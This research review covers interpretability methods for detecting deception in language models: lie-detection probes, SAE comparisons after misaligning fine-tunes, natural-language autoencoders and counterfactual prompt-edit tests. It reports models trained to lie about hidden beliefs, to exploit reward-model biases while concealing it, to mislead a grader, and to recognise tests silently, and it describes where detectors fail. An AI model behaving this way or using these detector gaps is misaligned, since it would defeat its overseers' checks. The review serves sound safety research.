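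Cooney and colleagues asked whether probes also work when a model lies because of its training rather than an instruction in the prompt. They define lying as stating something false while believing otherwise, so a model that has merely learned to say that the sky is green may not count. They therefore trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to reason openly about a hidden belief or behaviour and then deny it in the final answer. One model believed that the user was a woman and chose feminine verb forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but when asked, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

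The next table gives the median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probe, mean over the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe, one token | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on unrelated yes/no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The Did-You-Lie probe avoids pooling. The researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message and read the activations on the word "yes" or "no", so every conversation has one comparable position. This probe kept the most signal, but its score of 0.65 is still poor.

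The standard probe's AUROC fell less sharply, from 0.91 to 0.75. It still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, but the threshold set on ordinary answers no longer fitted. Performance also depended on the kind of lie. When a model was simply prompted to hide the user's gender, without any training, the standard probe was already close to chance, while the Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85.

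A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favours this model because the researchers kept only cases where the belief was visible in the reasoning.

### Latents before and after fine-tuning

Training a probe for deception requires examples of deception. Comparing a model from before and after a suspicious round of training can reveal what changed, even if the analyst doesn't know what to look for. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used an SAE to make this comparison for GPT-4o, after training on narrow tasks such as writing insecure code had caused emergent misalignment. Misaligned persona latents became more active, including one that represented a toxic persona.

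*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) partly replicated the result on two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice made both give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The study read the activations at the last token of the prompt template, just before the answer begins. Every prompt has this position, whatever its length, so there was nothing to pool over tokens. It then calculated the average shift over many prompts,

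d = mean(a after) − mean(a before),

and scored each latent by the cosine similarity between d and the latent's direction. Ten Llama latents that the study selected as relevant to misalignment scored between 0.079 and 0.134. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, unrelated directions typically have similarities of about 0.016, so these scores are still well above chance.

The ten latents came from the 200 highest-scoring of 131,072. The study chose them by hand, using labels written by a language model and a test of whether strengthening each latent made the model pick harmful options in multiple-choice questions. They included latents for an evil persona, psychological manipulation and scams. Qwen had latents for sarcasm, cruelty and fictional villains. Setting the ten latents to zero in a single layer of each model clearly reduced the share of misaligned answers but did not eliminate them.

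Training on good medical advice also strengthened many of the same latents, though usually less than training on bad advice did. The study's tentative explanation is that the original chat model strongly suppresses these latents and almost any further training loosens the suppression. An analyst therefore can't conclude from a rise in "evil persona" alone that the training data were harmful, and needs to compare the model with one trained on harmless data of the same kind.

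The changes were fairly stable when the study repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds:

| | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the top 200 for all three seeds | 145 | 158 |
| Of the ten selected latents, in the top 200 for all three seeds | 10 | 5 |

Nine of the ten Qwen latents appeared for at least two seeds. All these runs used the same SAE, so they show that the training effect is repeatable but don't show that another SAE would have the same latents. SAEs trained only on general text yielded fewer latents related to misalignment than SAEs also trained on chat conversations.

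Several of the latents that become less active could make a misaligned model behave well again when OpenAI strengthened them. Suppressing many of the same latents in the original model did little to make it misaligned.

The method works best when training has one broad effect, because an average over prompts can hide a large shift on a few of them. More varied training also changes many latents for harmless reasons, and OpenAI expects ranking latents by change in activation to find even fewer relevant ones after such training.

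### Natural-language autoencoders

Probes and SAEs both fix their coordinates in advance, so a strategy that lacks a suitable coordinate is hard to see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use ordinary language as the common format instead. Their natural-language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation vector h into a short text z, and the reconstructor tries to recover h from that text alone. Training minimises

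L = ‖h − AR(z)‖²,

averaged over many activations, where AR(z) is the reconstructed vector. If always guessing the average activation would give an error of 10 and the NLA's error is 3, it explains 70% of the variance. The NLAs in the study explained 60 to 80%.

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable, so the two models could develop a private code, and some early runs did produce garbled text. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbalizer during the main training for drifting too far from its starting point. After training, paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French barely worsened the reconstruction, which is evidence against a hidden code.

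For the script with the forbidden macro, the NLA's texts described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model's visible output contained no such reasoning. An analyst can search, sort or cluster such texts from thousands of transcripts with ordinary software. But the texts contain many false details. For instance, the text for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens were more often true.

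The researchers looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. To compare whole transcripts, they still had to pool results from individual tokens. They drew 50 random tokens from the answers in each transcript, generated a text for each token, and counted the transcript as positive if at least one text mentioned an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were positive, and in seven of these ten the model never voiced any suspicion. Two of 50 transcripts from real coding work were positive, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

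The rule can miss a brief thought. In a test designed to tempt the model into blackmail, the model voiced suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, probably because the 50-token sample missed the few relevant sentences in answers several thousand tokens long. If 20 of 4,000 tokens carry the signal, a random sample of 50 misses all of them 78% of the time. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the share of positive transcripts, as expected if the measure tracks suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons, because a share of 20% doesn't mean that the model was suspicious 20% of the time.

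Another test of NLAs was an audit of a model with a hidden aim. The model's training data included an invented paper about 52 biases in the reward models that developers use to grade answers. One bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. A language-model agent then had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting grading errors.

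Agents with an NLA sometimes succeeded without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and found NLA texts that described this as a known bias of reward models. SAEs did not reliably help. They revealed a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the biases.

Several details limit the result. The researchers built the NLA from the misaligned model, so the NLA's weights already contained knowledge of the invented paper. Explanations from an NLA for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Agents with an NLA did not find significantly more of the individual biases than agents without one. Agents that could search only the data containing the invented paper did well without an NLA, and adding one did not help. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to give credit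 for evidence from the model's internals, which an earlier version had undervalued.

A related tool, the activation oracle, is a language model that answers questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Using the same question each time gives direct answers that are easier to compare across inputs, but the question also suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by about 10%, and that the oracles' answers sometimes included made-up reasons, stated confidently.

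### Predicting the effect of prompt edits

A plausible description of an activation may not explain the model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations by what they help an observer predict. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the NLAs. The study's system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and picks out unexpected behaviours. An investigating agent then edits the prompt in different ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

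In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range of results for a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 explanations. The parameter names caused most of these errors, since the error occurred in 1 of 30 explanations after the agent renamed them to a and b.

A second language model, the predictor, reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The measured results determine the correct answer, which is yes if the edit changed the frequency by at least 50 points and no if it changed it by at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues left out cases in between. Some predictors could also query one of three tools up to five times. The table gives the predictors' AUROC on 1,294 edits for Gemma-3-27B.

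| Information | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and two of them clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The conclusion was the same with more queries, more tokens per query, a second target model and automatically improved instructions.

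Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in the NLA's texts. These usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but almost never a causal link between them. The texts given to the predictor contained an explicit statement of the link for only 3 of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour (0.6%). Weaker hints appeared for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that did not. These hints barely improved the predictions, because the conversation already contained much the same clues.

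The texts could also mislead. In one conversation, Gemma had to look up the goals of a streaming channel that the user had not named, and it entered "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's texts on those tokens were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference and lowered its probability of an effect from 0.56 to 0.32, but the edit eliminated the behaviour. In general, the NLA made predictors more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect, which lowered accuracy on edits that mattered from 73% to 63% and raised it on the others from 74% to 81%.

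All three tools read activations, which record what was present but not what the model used. The study did not test attributions. Karvonen and colleagues say that activations may lack the causal information altogether, or that current tools may fail to extract it.

They attribute the contrast with earlier audits to how the models acquired their behaviour. Narrow fine-tuning often leaves a concept in the activations that has no source in the prompt, such as reward-model bias when the user requests a recipe, and an auditor can look for such unrelated concepts. The behaviours in CHIVE came from ordinary features of the prompt, such as a parameter name, which the predictor already had access to.

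Karvonen and colleagues say that CHIVE's behaviours are also simpler than those in Anthropic's own audits, where a model might write code to fool a grader, and that more sophisticated behaviour may have clearer internal representations. Auditors also often want to know what a model believed, not which edit would have changed its answer. But a claim about what a model believed can imply a prediction. For example, finding that a model considered a forbidden action legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have taken the action had it thought otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

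Samuel Marks, a co-author, commented on a forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, that the result lowered his opinion of the tools but did not test their best use. He expects them to help most when experiments on the prompt are impractical. For example, a model may refrain from serious harm only because it suspects a test, and it is very hard to write a prompt that offers a realistic chance to kill someone. CHIVE also required each behaviour to occur in at least 30% of answers, so it provides little evidence about rare strategies.

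The tools could still be useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had considered, but in four published cases where an NLA had suggested a cause, a model could often have proposed the right one without it. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour in each case and asked for five possible causes. In at least 60% of attempts, the NLA's suggested cause was among the first three guesses. The NLA may still have helped researchers choose between hypotheses in these cases.

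### Deception as an intentional description

All these searches assume that deception leaves a recognisable trace inside the model. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* questions this assumption. Calling a system deceptive is an intentional description, because it attributes beliefs and aims to the system. Interpretability research produces algorithmic descriptions of how the system computes its outputs. The essay argues that nobody knows in general how to translate one kind of description into the other.

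Sometimes an intentional state is simple to translate into a model's internals. Models have a "refusal direction" in their activations that reliably triggers a refusal, so an analyst can read the decision from one variable. But an intentional state could also consist of several simpler states, have overlapping representations in different places, or exist only in the way the whole system works. For example, a chess program that searches through possible moves "knows" that one move is better than another, but no single part of the program contains this fact. The essay compares searching for it to seeing all the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asking where the university is.

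If deception is like this, even a complete dictionary could have no latent for it. The failed search for labelled latents in *The Secret Agenda* is consistent with this possibility, but a poor dictionary or poor labels could also explain it.

The essay suggests looking for the abilities that strategic deception requires, including a model of the world, knowledge of one's own situation, beliefs about the user, long-term aims and hidden reasoning. Each might have a simpler counterpart in the activations, and a vector of several such measurements could be more informative than a single deception score. Most of these abilities also occur in honest behaviour, so a high score on any one is not suspicious in itself.

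One commenter on the essay argued that researchers can make progress on particular states without a general theory, and that even learning that one half of a network implements a behaviour would be useful. Another predicted that partial solutions would have great practical value. One of the essay's authors conceded that the essay's doubts about reliable detectors may have been overconfident, and that a probe trained on examples might not require a solution to the general problem. But someone would still have to decide which examples count as lies, usually based on behaviour.

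A more specific proposal in the same discussion is to detect lying instead of strategic deception. If "the model believes X" has a simple counterpart inside the model, a detector could compare that belief with the model's output. The author doubted that this would extend from facts such as the capital of France to judgements such as "this safeguard is adequate". The detector would also have to identify the relevant belief for each statement. A model could also deceive without lying in this sense, by giving users the answers they want without representing whether those answers are true.

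When Cooney and colleagues built their test models, they had to establish what a model believed before they could prove it was lying, which is already a form of lie detection. Their tests could therefore include only lies that some method can detect, but the lies that matter most for safety may be the ones no current method can verify.
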